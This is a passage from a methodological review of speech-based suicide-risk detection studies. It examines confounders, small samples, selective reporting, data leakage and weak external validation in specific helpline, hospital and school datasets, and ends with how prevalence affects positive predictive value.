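A participant-level split ensures that a model is tested only on new voices, but it does not remove other differences between the at-risk group and the comparison group, because those differences appear in both the training and test data. In the invented study, suppose that 14 of the 20 at-risk people are under 30, compared with 8 of the 40 people in the comparison group. A model that has learned only to recognise young voices would flag these 22 people. Its sensitivity would be 70%, its specificity 80% and its accuracy 77%, the same figures as in the first section. If the team recruited another 60 people at the same clinic in the same way, the model would probably do about as well.

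Age is a confounder in this example. It differs between the groups and affects the voice, so a model can detect age instead of suicide risk. The team can see this by scoring the model separately on younger and older people. The model flags everyone under 30 and nobody else, so its balanced accuracy is 50% in both age groups.

### Looking behind an overall score

Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revealing Confounding Biases* that overall scores can hide this kind of failure, especially in small studies that record each person once. Age, sex and accent all affect speech and can easily bias a model. They propose a simple benchmark model for estimating how much such confounders inflate a speech model's overall score, and they demonstrate it on existing health datasets.

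Another basic check is to predict the groups from the suspected confounders alone. In the invented study, age alone gives a balanced accuracy of 75%, so a voice model's score of 75% is no evidence that it detects anything besides age. If the voice model scored 85%, it must be using something else as well, though that could be another confounder.

Comparing overall scores in this way can be inconclusive. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) tested whether chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, could be detected from the voice. On the full dataset, models that used demographic information, voice or both were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers then repeatedly drew pairs of people of the same age, one with the disease and one without. On these pairs, age and sex predicted the disease no better than chance, but voice models still had AUCs between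 0.665 and 0.717. The voices therefore contained information about the disease that the comparison on the full dataset had not shown.

Confounding may explain only part of a result. *Manifestation of depression in speech* compared a voice model with models that used only age and sex. The voice model had an F1 score of 0.34 for depressed participants, compared with 0.16 for age and sex. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. The paper also cites earlier depression models that had learned only to tell women's voices from men's.

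### Why a few dozen people are too few to match

The hypothetical team could try to remove the effect of age by pairing people of similar age from the two groups. This would give eight pairs under 30 and six among older participants, leaving 28 of the original 60 people. An accuracy of 75% on 28 people has a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 87%. If the team also matched on sex, antidepressant use and type of phone, with two options for each, the two age groups would become 16 combinations for only 20 at-risk people, many of whom would have no suitable partner.

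Statistical adjustment keeps everyone in the analysis, but the team has to estimate the effect of each confounder from the same 60 people. Where the groups barely overlap on a confounder such as age, the estimate depends mostly on the statistical model's assumptions. A team with six older at-risk participants can learn very little about how the signs of suicide risk in speech differ between ages 25 and 50.

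Small groups also differ by chance. If half of a clinic's potential recruits take a medication that has nothing to do with suicide risk, the share taking it will still differ by at least 20 percentage points between a group of 20 and a group of 40 about 17% of the time. With five such characteristics, independent of one another, the chance of at least one gap that large is about 61%. With 1,000 people in each group, that chance is practically zero.

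Larger samples do not remove differences that come from recruitment. People at high risk are more likely to be in hospital, to be depressed and to be taking medication, however many of them a team records. Several of these differences are hard to check in published studies:

- **Age and sex.** Of the 33 studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed, 11 gave no age category. Seven included only men and one only women. A single-sex sample prevents the model from using sex as a shortcut, but the result may not apply to the other sex. In one study in the review, at-risk women had lower-pitched voices than other women when they answered an open question, while men showed no difference.
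- **Medication.** *Voice Analysis for Neurological Disorder Recognition* points out that researchers seldom report medication, although side effects may alter speech. If most at-risk patients take a sedating drug and the comparison group does not, a model may detect the drug.
- **Microphone, room and phone line.** According to *Listening to the Mind*, measurements such as spectral slope, which describes how energy falls off towards higher frequencies, change with the microphone and the room, while pitch is more stable. A team that recruits its two groups at different sites therefore risks training a model to recognise the site.

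Recording conditions do not always seriously confound results. *PathBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that assess disordered speech, found that noise in the recordings was only weakly related to how intelligible the speakers were in most of its datasets. Age was also weakly related to intelligibility in most datasets, but in one the correlation was −0.54. Suicide researchers could run the same check on their own recordings with little effort.

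Depression is the hardest confounder to separate from suicide risk because the two often occur together. Accuracy fell sharply when Yünden and colleagues compared suicidal patients with other depressed patients. But *Open-access AI-detected auditory findings of depression and suicide risk* cites research that distinguished depressed from pre-suicidal speech with up to 90% accuracy when speakers read aloud and about 86% in interviews. Depression therefore does not explain every positive result, although the groups in that line of research were usually small.

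One solution is to recruit only people with depression, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD*, so that a model cannot succeed by detecting the diagnosis. It could still succeed by detecting how severe the depression is, so the team also tested what speech adds to a measure of symptom severity.

### 280 of 281 callers

The most accurate result in the field comes from the study of Australian telephone calls by Iyer and colleagues. They make a reasonable case that their setting was realistic. Many earlier studies recorded hospital patients under laboratory conditions and treated suicide risk as fixed, whereas these callers were seeking help at the time, often over poor lines with background noise.

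The labels were also assigned more carefully than most. Callers answered screening questions about their intentions, and the counsellor rated the risk at the end of the call. Six psychologists who did not know that rating then assessed the calls again with the Columbia scale. Their agreement on 12 calls used to check consistency had a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

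The model correctly identified 76 of the 77 callers at imminent risk (95% interval 93.0% to 99.8%) and all 204 callers at low risk (95% interval 98.2% to 100%) when results were counted by person instead of by speech frame.

The model probably gave all of a caller's frames the same classification. A 40-millisecond frame may contain part of a vowel, a consonant or a breath, so some frames from almost any caller should look untypical. Yet the model got every frame right for 280 callers and every frame wrong for the other one. The team averaged the scores of each caller's frames and set the cut-off on those averages, which would explain this result. The 99.85% accuracy per frame therefore seems to be the share of callers classified correctly, 280 of 281, weighted by how much each one spoke.

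Iyer and colleagues conclude that a short exchange would be enough to classify a caller, for instance with a chatbot that sorts incoming calls. But each caller contributed an average of about 1,670 frames, or half a minute of speech, from segments a person had selected by hand. The paper does not report how accurate the model is after five or ten seconds.

The frame counts are also inconsistent. The team started with 1,752,618 frames and removed 1,283,286 silent ones, which leaves 469,332. However, it reports that same number as the frames classified correctly, out of a reported total of 470,032. The 700-frame difference is too small to affect the accuracy, but it leaves the true total unclear.

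### What could and could not explain the result

The Australian study's high accuracy needs an explanation, particularly because the Chinese hotline study described earlier reached only 75%. Several features of the Australian study could have raised its accuracy, but rough calculations suggest that none of them is enough to explain the result.

The team left out 236 moderate-risk calls, nearly as many as it kept. This makes the remaining calls easier to classify, but voice would still have to track risk very closely. If severity among the sampled calls follows a bell curve, a voice score would need a correlation of about 0.95 with severity to classify 280 of these 281 callers correctly. Even 98% accuracy, the lower end of the interval, would require a correlation of about 0.9.

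Fifteen of the 77 imminent-risk calls came from an emergency service in Canberra, which supplied no low-risk calls. A model could have recognised that service by its phone line or by the way people speak to an emergency operator. But the other 62 imminent-risk calls came from the same helpline as all the low-risk calls, and the model classified all 62 correctly. The only caller it missed was from the emergency service. A model that recognised only the service would have correctly classified 219 of the 281 callers, or 78%.

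The cut-off and the features raise the problem of selection. The team chose the cut-off that worked best on the held-out callers, which gives the accuracy a small advantage. A single cut-off cannot separate two groups whose scores overlap, however, and the AUC, which needs no cut-off, was also 1.0. (The 0.985 in the abstract, which Marie and colleagues list as an AUC, is the area under a different curve, one that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity.)

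The team also appears to have used all the calls when it reduced 36 voice measures to 11. If all 36 had been independent noise, choosing the best 11 in this way would produce a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Early selection inflates accuracy far less here than in the invented example with 570 features and 60 people, because this study had fewer measures to choose from and 281 callers.

An earlier step in the same paper makes the result more puzzling. Before training the final model, the team fitted a statistical model to 3,070 segments of speech, about 11 per call, using 12 voice measures. It explained 12% of the variance in risk level, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.72 for a single segment. Averaging 11 segments would classify about 93% of callers correctly if a caller's segments were independent, but they aren't, because they share a voice and a phone line. With a correlation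 of 0.5 between segments, the accuracy would be about 77%, not much better than the 73% from labelling every caller low risk.

The final model may have found patterns that the earlier one missed, because it used measurements from individual frames as well as whole segments. But it was built from similar curves for 11 of the same 12 measures, so it is unclear where such a large improvement would come from.

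The earlier model gave each call its own baseline. The description of the final model also mentions such "random components" but does not explain what baseline a held-out caller received. The psychologists who rated the calls also chose which segments to analyse, so a caller's apparent risk may have influenced their choice. The paper treats each call as coming from a different caller and does not mention whether anyone called twice.

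Iyer and colleagues did not control for age, and they recommend that later studies do so. Age is unlikely to be the main reason for 280 correct answers out of 281, because the two groups would need to have almost no ages in common. Any other single confounder would also have to differ between nearly all the imminent-risk calls and nearly all the low-risk ones. The paper contains no sign of such a difference, and it describes the same recording format and preparation method for all calls.

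The result therefore remains unexplained. The model may have found a very strong signal, or something else in the data or analysis may have separated the groups. Individual callers' scores, the code and a new set of calls that includes callers at moderate risk would help explain it.

### Twenty patients in Augsburg

The two papers on emergency psychiatric patients in Augsburg, Germany, show how few people a large gain in accuracy can be based on. Unlike in many studies, a model could not do well here just by telling ill people from healthy ones, because all 20 patients had a psychiatric diagnosis and 15 were in a severe depressive episode.

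A doctor rated seven of the patients, four men and three women, as high risk. Both papers report balanced accuracy, which falls by 7.1 percentage points for each high-risk patient misclassified and by 3.8 points for each of the 13 lower-risk patients misclassified.

Gerczuk and colleagues took features from a neural network trained to recognise emotion in speech. With one model for everybody, the balanced accuracy was 45%, which corresponds to 9 or 10 of the 20 patients classified correctly. With separate models for women and men, it was 81%, which corresponds to 15 or 16 patients. The 36-point gain is a difference of five to seven patients.

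If the better version classified 16 patients correctly, it found six of the seven at high risk, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 49% to 97%. The paper gives an interval of 70% to 85% for the balanced accuracy. This is too narrow because the team resampled the 1,160 spoken phrases rather than the 20 patients, who each contributed 58 phrases.

The 81% was also the best of 24 results, from four sets of features and six ways of training the model. The median was 60%. A model that guessed at random would reach 81% about once in 200 attempts, and the chance of reaching it at least once in 24 independent attempts is 11%. The real chance is probably lower because the 24 versions shared the same patients and many of the same features. So the result is some evidence of a signal, but 81% is probably too high.

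Gerczuk and colleagues also found that high-risk men sounded more agitated than other men, while high-risk women sounded less agitated than other women and had lower voices. This could greatly affect how researchers build such models, but the pattern in women depends on only three high-risk patients. Whenever the team tested the women's model on one of them, its training data included only the other two. Other research gives mixed support. In the study with the open question mentioned above, only at-risk women had lower voices, but when participants read a text aloud, as they did in Augsburg, the difference appeared in both sexes.

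Amiriparian and colleagues, who very likely used the same recordings, report an accuracy of 66.2% from speech alone and 94.4% from speech combined with patient history. The speech figure is the best of another 24 results, whose median was 51%. It came from recordings of single vowels totaling 28 seconds across all 20 patients.

The abstract presents the 28-point difference as the improvement from adding patient history. That difference corresponds to about four high-risk or seven lower-risk patients. A comparison of patient history with and without speech is more useful for judging what the voice adds. The table gives this comparison for the picture descriptions, which produced the 94.4% figure.

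| Information about the patient | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, height and weight | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| Also past suicide attempts | 81.9% | 74.3% |
| Also hopelessness, trauma and other risk factors | 85.7% | 71.7% |
| Also stress, substance use and mania | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| Also self-injury without suicidal intent | 81.9% | 94.4% |
| Also a depression score | 81.9% | 84.5% |

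Most of the model's accuracy came from information about past suicide attempts. With that and basic demographic information, the model classified 17 of the 20 patients correctly without any speech data, assuming the same groups of 7 and 13. The doctor who rated the patients probably knew about their past attempts, so the model may partly have reconstructed how the doctor reached the rating.

In the best case, adding picture descriptions raised the figure from 81.9% to 94.4%, a difference of about two patients. On their own, picture descriptions scored 45.2%. Amiriparian and colleagues suggest that describing a picture takes more mental effort than reading and so reveals more about a patient's state. That may be true, but across all the combinations of patient information and speech they tried, adding speech raised the result in 8 cases and lowered it in 32. Adding one more item of patient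 history raised the figure for picture descriptions from 60.3% to 94.4%. With 20 patients, classifying a few of them differently can change a model's result this much.

### Recordings of people who later died by suicide

Krautz, Volkening and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of suicide using web based voice recordings analyzed by artificial intelligence*, compared public web recordings of people who later died by suicide with those of a matched comparison group. The AUC was 0.74. For people who died within 12 months of the recording, it was 0.85, with an accuracy of 76%.

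The outcome does not depend on what anyone was willing to disclose, which removes a major weakness of the other studies. The higher AUC for the last 12 months also fits the idea that the voice changes as a crisis approaches, but it is less certain because it comes from only part of the sample. With 30 people in each group, for example, an AUC of 0.85 would have a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.95, and much of the gap between the two results could be due to chance.

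Matching is the right response to confounding, and it is easier with public recordings because there are many more people to choose from than in one clinic. However, it controls only for the characteristics that researchers match on. Web recordings come from different years, rooms and microphones, and the speakers may have been ill, taking medication or under public pressure, which is hard to establish afterwards. They may also differ from people who call a helpline or come to an emergency department.

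Krautz and colleagues report that their results held up when they varied the analysis pipeline. This makes it less likely that the AUC came from one lucky choice of method, which was the concern with the 1,764 pipelines. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because a difference in how or when the two groups were recorded would be in the data whichever pipeline the team used.

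## How models perform on later visits, other datasets and held-out test groups

Tests on new data can expose problems that cross-validation misses. A model may rely on a difference in how the team recorded its two groups, which may not exist at another clinic, and a pipeline that scored well by luck will usually score lower on new people. How much these tests expose depends on whether the people, the place and the time are all new. In suicide research, most tests that authors call "validation" or "independent" changed only one of these. When a team reports scores from both development and a later test, the later score is usually lower.

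### Tests within the original sample

The "validation" in the title of the smartphone study by Lyu and colleagues refers to five-fold cross-validation on 96 students, all from one university and one round of recruitment. In the study's first stage, a separate group of 54 students rated candidate sentences for the reading task. The team gives independent evaluation as a reason for keeping the groups apart, but nobody tested the model on the first group.

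The team could have run a somewhat stronger test with recordings it already had. After quality checks, 715 students were eligible for screening, and most of those left out of the final 96 had presumably screened negative. Running the finished model on the excluded students' recordings would have shown how often it wrongly flags students who screen negative. In cross-validation it wrongly flagged 10 of 48 (about 21%).

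The Chinese hotline study, *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, set test data aside before training. The researchers wanted to fill a gap they saw in the Australian helpline study, which classified 280 of 281 callers correctly but had no separate test set. They randomly split 164 calls, training the model on about 80% and testing it on the remaining 33 or so, and kept all clips from each call in the same set. The test callers were therefore new to the model, unless someone had phoned twice, but their calls came from the same hotline and 15-month period as the training calls.

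The 75% accuracy is calculated over clips rather than callers. Most of the published figures fit a test set of 57 clips, 21 of them high-risk. On that basis, the best model classified 43 clips correctly, while labeling every clip low risk would get 36 right, or 63%. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy is 63% to 85% if each clip is treated as a separate person, and about 58% to 87% if the sample size is taken to be 33 calls.

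The 75% is also the best of eight results on the same test set. Four types of model scored between 38% and 49% with 50 basic acoustic features, and between 58% and 75% with 50 features chosen from a set of 6,373. The authors attribute the higher scores to the richer features, and they may be right, since telephone sound is poor and simple measurements may miss a lot.

Data leakage could produce the same pattern. The team chose the 50 richer features by how closely each was related to the risk labels, and the paper does not say that they used only the training calls. The team did not select among the basic features, so any such leakage would have raised only the richer set's scores.

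### The same patients two months later

Min and colleagues tested a within-person model on recordings made after the ones used to develop it. The model compares a patient's voice with their voice two months earlier and predicts whether their suicide risk has clearly worsened, using changes in 13 acoustic features along with age, sex and past suicide attempts. The team counted a patient as clearly worse if their Beck scale score had risen by at least 25%, or if they had harmed themselves or attempted suicide in the meantime.

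The team developed the model on changes between the first visit and the two-month visit, using 10-fold cross-validation, and then applied it to changes between two and four months. The patient numbers below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | First two months | Next two months |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 77 | 55 |
| Patients who worsened | 22 | 17 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 15 | 4 |
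| Others correctly left unflagged | 46 of 55 | 30 of 38 |
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not worsened" | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76% | 51% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.56 |

On the later visits, the model was less accurate than a rule that never detects anyone, and its balanced accuracy was about what guessing would give. (The paper reports an F1 score of 56.8% for these visits, but its own precision and recall give about 28%.)

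This test used the same patients at a later time, although the paper calls it external validation. All 55 patients were among the original 77, because the 77 were everyone who had come back at two months. The recordings also overlap, since each patient's two-month recording ends the first interval and begins the second. Testing on the same people is reasonable for a tool meant to follow known patients, but it should also be an easy test, so the drop in accuracy is a bad sign.

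Only 17 patients worsened, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for the later AUC runs from about 0.39 to 0.73, which includes both 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, and the original 0.67. The test provides no evidence that the model works, though it doesn't prove that the model is useless.

The first result may be partly due to luck in choosing features. The team measured 60 features and found five that had changed differently in the patients who worsened, but about three would do so by chance. It also compared several types of model and reported the best one. Accuracy also depended on how the team defined worsening. When it counted any rise of at least one point on the Beck scale as worsening, the best accuracy in the first interval was 67.5%, compared with 58% for always answering "not worsened".

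Medication is another possible explanation. During the first two months, the average antipsychotic dose rose among patients who got worse and fell among the others. Antipsychotics can affect the voice, so the model may have partly learned to detect changes in dose. During the next two months, dose changes no longer differed significantly between the two groups, so a model that relied on them could no longer have used them to tell the groups apart. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of medication from those of suicidal thoughts.

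The study also recorded 53 patients at eight months and 50 at twelve, but the team did not use those visits to test the within-person model. The other model, which compares patients with one another and was 69% accurate, was not tested on any later visit. The team acknowledges that, for this model, it treated repeated recordings from the same patients as independent. It calls this common practice and cites the study of US veterans, but that study split its recordings by participant.

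### New pupils from the same 47 schools

The largest speech datasets in the field come from a school screening programme in Yunfu, a city in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The first paper, *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection Using Whisper and Large Language Models*, covered 1,179 pupils. *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection* (Lei, Cui and colleagues, 2026) each covered 1,223. A fourth paper, *The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), describes a public competition with recordings of 600 pupils.

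The four papers very probably use overlapping samples from a single group of pupils. Three of them report 47 schools, and the fourth cites two of the others as the source of its data. Adding the four samples together gives more than 4,200 participants, but the real number is probably close to 1,223.

The number of people tested is much smaller again, because the teams used most pupils for training.

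| Paper | Pupils | People tested | Best accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* | 1,179 | 119 | 80.7% | 73% to 87% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,223 | 77 (inferred) | 75.8% | 65% to 84% |
| Lei and colleagues | 1,223 | 120 (inferred) | 80.8% | 73% to 87% |
| Wu and colleagues | 600 | About 100 | 74% | 65% to 82% |

The two inferred test group sizes come from the published accuracies, which fit groups of those sizes. Li and colleagues tested fewer pupils because they kept only those who completed all ten speaking tasks.

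In all four papers the pupils in the test group were new to the model, so these tests are stronger evidence for screening new people than the later visits in Seoul. But the teams split the data by pupil rather than by school. As far as the papers describe it, pupils from the same school could be in both the training and test groups, and interviewers recorded everyone with standardised equipment. A model that works in these 47 schools could still fail in other schools.

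The two figures above 80% also benefit from selection. In the 2024 paper, the team tried 13 combinations of speech and language models and trained each five times. The best combination averaged 76.8%, and the 80.7% is the best result from a vote among three of the models. Lei and colleagues likewise reached 80.8% with a vote among three systems, while their best single system averaged 75.5%. Voting can legitimately improve accuracy because different models make different mistakes, but neither paper makes clear that the team chose the three models without looking at the test results.

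Lei and colleagues give a 95% interval of 74.0% to 77.0% for the 75.5% result. This interval shows how much the result varied when they retrained the system from different random starting points and tested it on the same pupils. An interval that accounts for which pupils happened to be in the test group of 120 would run from about 67% to 82%.

Li and colleagues and Lei and colleagues used the same ten tasks but got their best results from different ones. Lei's team got its best result, 75.5%, when pupils introduced themselves, and 68.2% when they described how they handle distress. The team reports that self-introduction was significantly better than nearly all the other tasks and attributes this to the emotional openness that the question invites. Li's team got 66.7% from self-introduction and its best result, 75.8%, from the question about distress. The teams used different models, which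 may suit different tasks. With so few pupils tested, the ranking of the tasks could also be due to chance. The average over all ten tasks in Li's study, which does not depend on choosing the best one, was 65.6%.

### How much of the result comes from sound

The Yunfu papers also show how well older methods perform on a larger dataset. Each team that tried a standard set of 88 acoustic features with a support vector machine got accuracy close to chance. In both the 2024 and the 2026 paper, this method was right 53.7% of the time on self-introductions. Labelling every pupil at risk would be right about 53% of the time. Labelling all girls at risk and all boys not at risk would be right for 58% of the 1,223 pupils, because more of the at-risk group were girls.

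Lei and colleagues contrast this with the AUC of 0.78 that similar acoustic methods had achieved among 124 US veterans. Lei's team trained a new model, and the language, age group and speaking task all differed, so the comparison does not test the veterans' model. Even so, they found almost no signal in a much larger sample, using a method that had looked promising among the veterans.

The better results came from large models that other developers had already trained on huge collections of speech or text. One of these, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, averaged 75.8% in the 2024 paper and 72.0% in the 2026 paper when applied to the audio of self-introductions. Because Whisper was built to transcribe speech, the information it extracts from a recording includes much of what the person said.

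Reading tasks give a cleaner measure of the voice because everyone says the same words. Lei's team reached 63.6% accuracy on a short fable and 62.6% on a list of words. With about 120 pupils tested, the confidence interval around such a figure runs from about 55% to 72%. Differences in reading skill and the unequal numbers of girls and boys could also contribute to these results, though the team found similar accuracy for both sexes on self-introductions.

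Both papers tested a combination of two smaller pretrained models, one for sound and one for text, on self-introductions from different versions of the same dataset. The combination averaged 69.4% in the 2024 paper and 61.6% in the 2026 paper. The second paper included 44 more pupils, divided the data differently into training and test groups, and made some changes to the model. None of these changes seems likely to have made the task 8 points harder, but a difference that large can easily occur by chance in a test group of about 120.

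### A competition with hidden labels

A team that knows the labels of its test group can keep adjusting a model until the test result looks good. The SpeechWellness Challenge prevented this because only its organisers had the test labels. Wu and colleagues divided 600 pupils, half of them at risk, into a training group of 400, a development group of 100 and a test group of 100. Competitors received the labels for the first two groups and could use the development group to compare their models.

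Each pupil answered a question about distress, read the fable aloud and described a picture of a face. To protect the pupils' identities, the organisers altered the timbre of their voices while keeping the rhythm and melody. They also provided two baseline models for competitors to beat, one using the standard acoustic features and the other combining pretrained models for sound and text.

| | Development group | Test group |
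|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 53% | 51% |
| Pretrained models for sound and text | 56% | 61% |
| Best of 186 entries | Not reported | 74% |

The standard features again did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time in this balanced sample. Only 14 of the 186 entries beat 61%. The altered voices are probably not the main reason for the low scores, because the stronger of the two starting models scored 60% on the test group with the original recordings, almost the same as with the altered ones. But the competition left out the self-introductions that gave the best results in two of the other papers, and it had fewer pupils for training.

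With 100 people in the test group, a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy between 60% and 78%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. If all 186 entries had a true accuracy of 54% and made their errors independently, about 69% of them would score above 51%, and about 12 entries would score above 61%. In the competition, 68.8% scored above 51%, and 14 entries scored above 61%. Luck could therefore account for most of the ranking, although the match doesn't prove that the entries were equally good, especially as they were all tested on the same 100 pupils.

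The winning system had probably found a real pattern in the recordings. If every entry had a true accuracy of 54%, the chance that any of them would reach 74% would be below 1%. The winner's true accuracy is likely to be somewhat below 74%, because that was the highest of 186 results.

In *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) turned the recordings into text, used language models to summarise anything that might relate to suicidal thoughts, and combined the summaries with the sound. Their best system scored 68% on the development group and 54% on the test group, whose labels were hidden from competing teams. A second system's score fell from 61% to 47%.

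Kim and colleagues suggest that their model's score fell by 14 points on the test group because of overfitting or a difference between the two groups of pupils. A difference between the groups is the less convincing explanation, because one of the organisers' baseline models scored higher on the test group and the other fell by only 2 points. Kim's team had compared 12 text models, three speech models and four combinations on the development group, so its best score there was probably too high. Scores on two groups of 100 typically differ by about 7 points by chance, so a 14-point fall would be unusual but possible even if the team had not picked the best of several models.

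Without the hidden test, the team could have published 68% as its result on held-out pupils. Readers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, because the data were split by participant and the development group was as large as the test groups in the other Yunfu papers.

### From interview rooms to a phone app

Lei and colleagues later used a phone app to collect recordings from another 460 pupils at 14 schools, a group they call an external validation cohort. These recordings were much noisier than the earlier ones, but the schools were in the same city and the team recruited pupils in much the same way. The team did not run its existing model on all 460 pupils, which would have been one of the strongest tests in the field.

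The team first trained the model further on some of the app recordings and then tested it on others. The reported accuracy of 77.9% is therefore for a model that had already adapted to the new setting. This is useful for a school service that could collect some labelled recordings of its own before using a model, but it does not show how well the model would work at a school that has none. The main text does not give the model's accuracy before this extra training or state how many of the 460 were in the test group.

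The 77.9% accuracy for app users is not directly comparable with the 80.8% from the interview recordings, because the two groups had different shares of at-risk pupils. About 53% of the interviewed pupils were at risk, compared with 99 of the 460 app users (21.5%). A rule that labels every app user "not at risk" would be right 78.5% of the time, slightly more often than the model.

Accuracy alone makes the model look worse than it is here. The paper also reports a macro-F1 score of 0.719, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. The constant rule, which labels no one at risk, would score only about 0.44. If the test group had the same mix as all 460 pupils, the published accuracy and macro-F1 imply a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of about 79%. The adapted model therefore seems to have distinguished the groups fairly well. About half of the pupils it flagged would have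 been at risk.

The certainty of this result depends on the size of the test group, which is not reported. If the team kept a tenth of the pupils for testing, as it did with the interviews, the test group included only about 10 at-risk pupils, and the confidence interval for a sensitivity near 74% would run from roughly 40% to 90%.

### Several hospitals in one sample

Researchers can also make a test more demanding by recruiting at several hospitals. Pestian and colleagues did this in their trial, which reports an AUC of 0.76 from sound. But their leave-one-out test held out only one person at a time, so the training data still included other people from the same hospital.

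Having several sites makes a sample more varied, which should help a model learn patterns that are not peculiar to one room or group of patients. But differences between the sites can also give the model a new shortcut. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 people, with 80 at risk at the first and 20 at the second. A model that identifies only the hospital, from its background noise or microphones, can label everyone at the first hospital at risk and everyone at the second not at risk. It would be right about 160 of the 200 people, or 80%, even with strict leave-one-out testing.

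Training on one hospital's recordings and testing on the other's removes this shortcut. All the training recordings then share the same background noise, so the model cannot use the noise to separate the two groups. With three or more hospitals, a team can hold out each in turn. The model may still learn differences between the hospitals it trains on, but these are unlikely to help at the one left out. The trial's published AUC may not depend on any such shortcut, but leave-one-out testing cannot rule it out.

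### Four sets of phone diaries

The most demanding tests train a model on data from one study and test it on data from another. Pillai and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Investigating generalizability of speech-based suicidal ideation detection using mobile phones*. Chen and colleagues report that the tests used four collections of spoken diaries from 786 people: 43 with major depression, 356 who heard voices, 209 with persecutory thoughts and 178 students. Testing on a different collection changes the people, the study and the speakers' main condition at once.

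Lyu and colleagues report that models often performed poorly across datasets, even when their results within a dataset looked strong. They treat this as a warning about their field, where nearly every published figure comes from a single dataset. The finding matters because all four datasets consist of phone recordings, and moving from a phone diary to a hospital interview or a helpline call would change the recording conditions even more.

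The original models may still have detected something related to suicidal thoughts, even though they transferred poorly. The four studies defined those thoughts through different scales or self-reports. A sign that separates students with suicidal thoughts from other students may also be common among people with persecutory thoughts, whatever their suicide risk. Because the studies differed in so many ways, it is hard to say which difference caused a model to fail.

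A model can also lose accuracy at a new clinic while still ranking people equally well. The invented team's model had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% with 20 people in the at-risk group and 40 in the comparison group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and a new clinic's microphones raise everyone's score by one standard deviation, the model would flag 94% of the at-risk group but also 56% of the comparison group, and its accuracy would fall from 77% to 60%. The AUC would not change, because the order of the scores would be the same. The new clinic could restore the accuracy by raising the threshold, if it had enough labelled recordings to find the right one.

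If the AUC also falls, a new threshold is not enough, because the model ranks people less accurately than before. This appears to have happened on the later visits in Seoul, where the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 even though the patients and equipment were the same.

The word-based models' AUC of 0.78 on interviews with school students is more encouraging. Words may transfer more easily than acoustic features because a transcript leaves out most of the effects of the microphone and the room.

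## How many participants and which tests a reliable figure needs

A team can avoid most of the errors described so far, but no single practice removes them all. A team that splits its data correctly can still report only the best of 50 pipelines, and a model trained on a large sample can still detect a medication instead of suicide risk.

| Practice | Error it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
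| Publishing the pipeline in advance | Reporting the best of many analyses | The chosen pipeline may be poor or leak data |
| Participant-level split | Recognising speakers | Choosing features on everyone; confounders |
| Nested cross-validation | Choosing features or settings with the test people's data | Reporting the best of several finished models; confounders |
| Locked test group, used once | Adjusting a model until the test result looks good | Too few test people, all from the same site |
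| Leaving out a whole site | Recognising the site | Confounders and procedures that all sites share |
| External cohort with the model and cut-off frozen | Relying on the original people, place and equipment | Confounders that recur elsewhere; unreliable labels |

To preregister a pipeline, a team publishes a dated plan before it analyses the recordings. The plan should fix the definition of risk, the rules for excluding people, the features, the type of model, the cut-off and the main measure of success. Lyu's team ran 1,764 pipelines on 96 students and got AUCs from 0.51 to 0.86. A team that had preregistered one of those pipelines could have got any AUC in that range, but it could not have picked the highest after seeing them all. It may still try other pipelines later if it tells readers which result came from the planned one.

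A locked test group consists of people whose data the team leaves untouched until the model is finished, and it provides a valid test only once. Ng and colleagues count repeated use of the same test data as leakage, even if no model trains on it, because developers gradually adapt their models to it.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, call it inefficient to set people aside for testing. They recommend developing the model on everyone, then validating it internally by resampling the same people. This is good advice for a small study. A fifth of 60 participants is 12 people, and if the model classified 10 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 55% to 95%. The team would learn more from nested cross-validation on all 60, and could then recruit new people for the locked test. With several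 thousand participants, a team can set aside a few hundred with little effect on training.

In a guide to evaluating prediction models, Gary Collins and colleagues use the term internal-external validation for tests in which a team holds out each clinic in turn. The spread in results between clinics matters as much as the average. If five clinics had an average AUC of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUC at a sixth clinic of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90.

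In an external test, the team has to fix both the model and the cut-off before seeing the results. With 20 at-risk people and 40 others, a model that guesses at random would reach a balanced accuracy of about 58% if the team chose the best cut-off afterwards. Even with both fixed, the model could succeed by picking up the effects of sedating medication, since at-risk people at the second hospital are probably also more likely to take it. The team therefore has to record medication and depression, and check whether the model still works among people who are similar in both.

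### Who should be in the test group

A test group should resemble the people whom the service would screen. The positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of people who are at risk:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 1,000 people and a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%.

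| At risk | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 198 | 4% |

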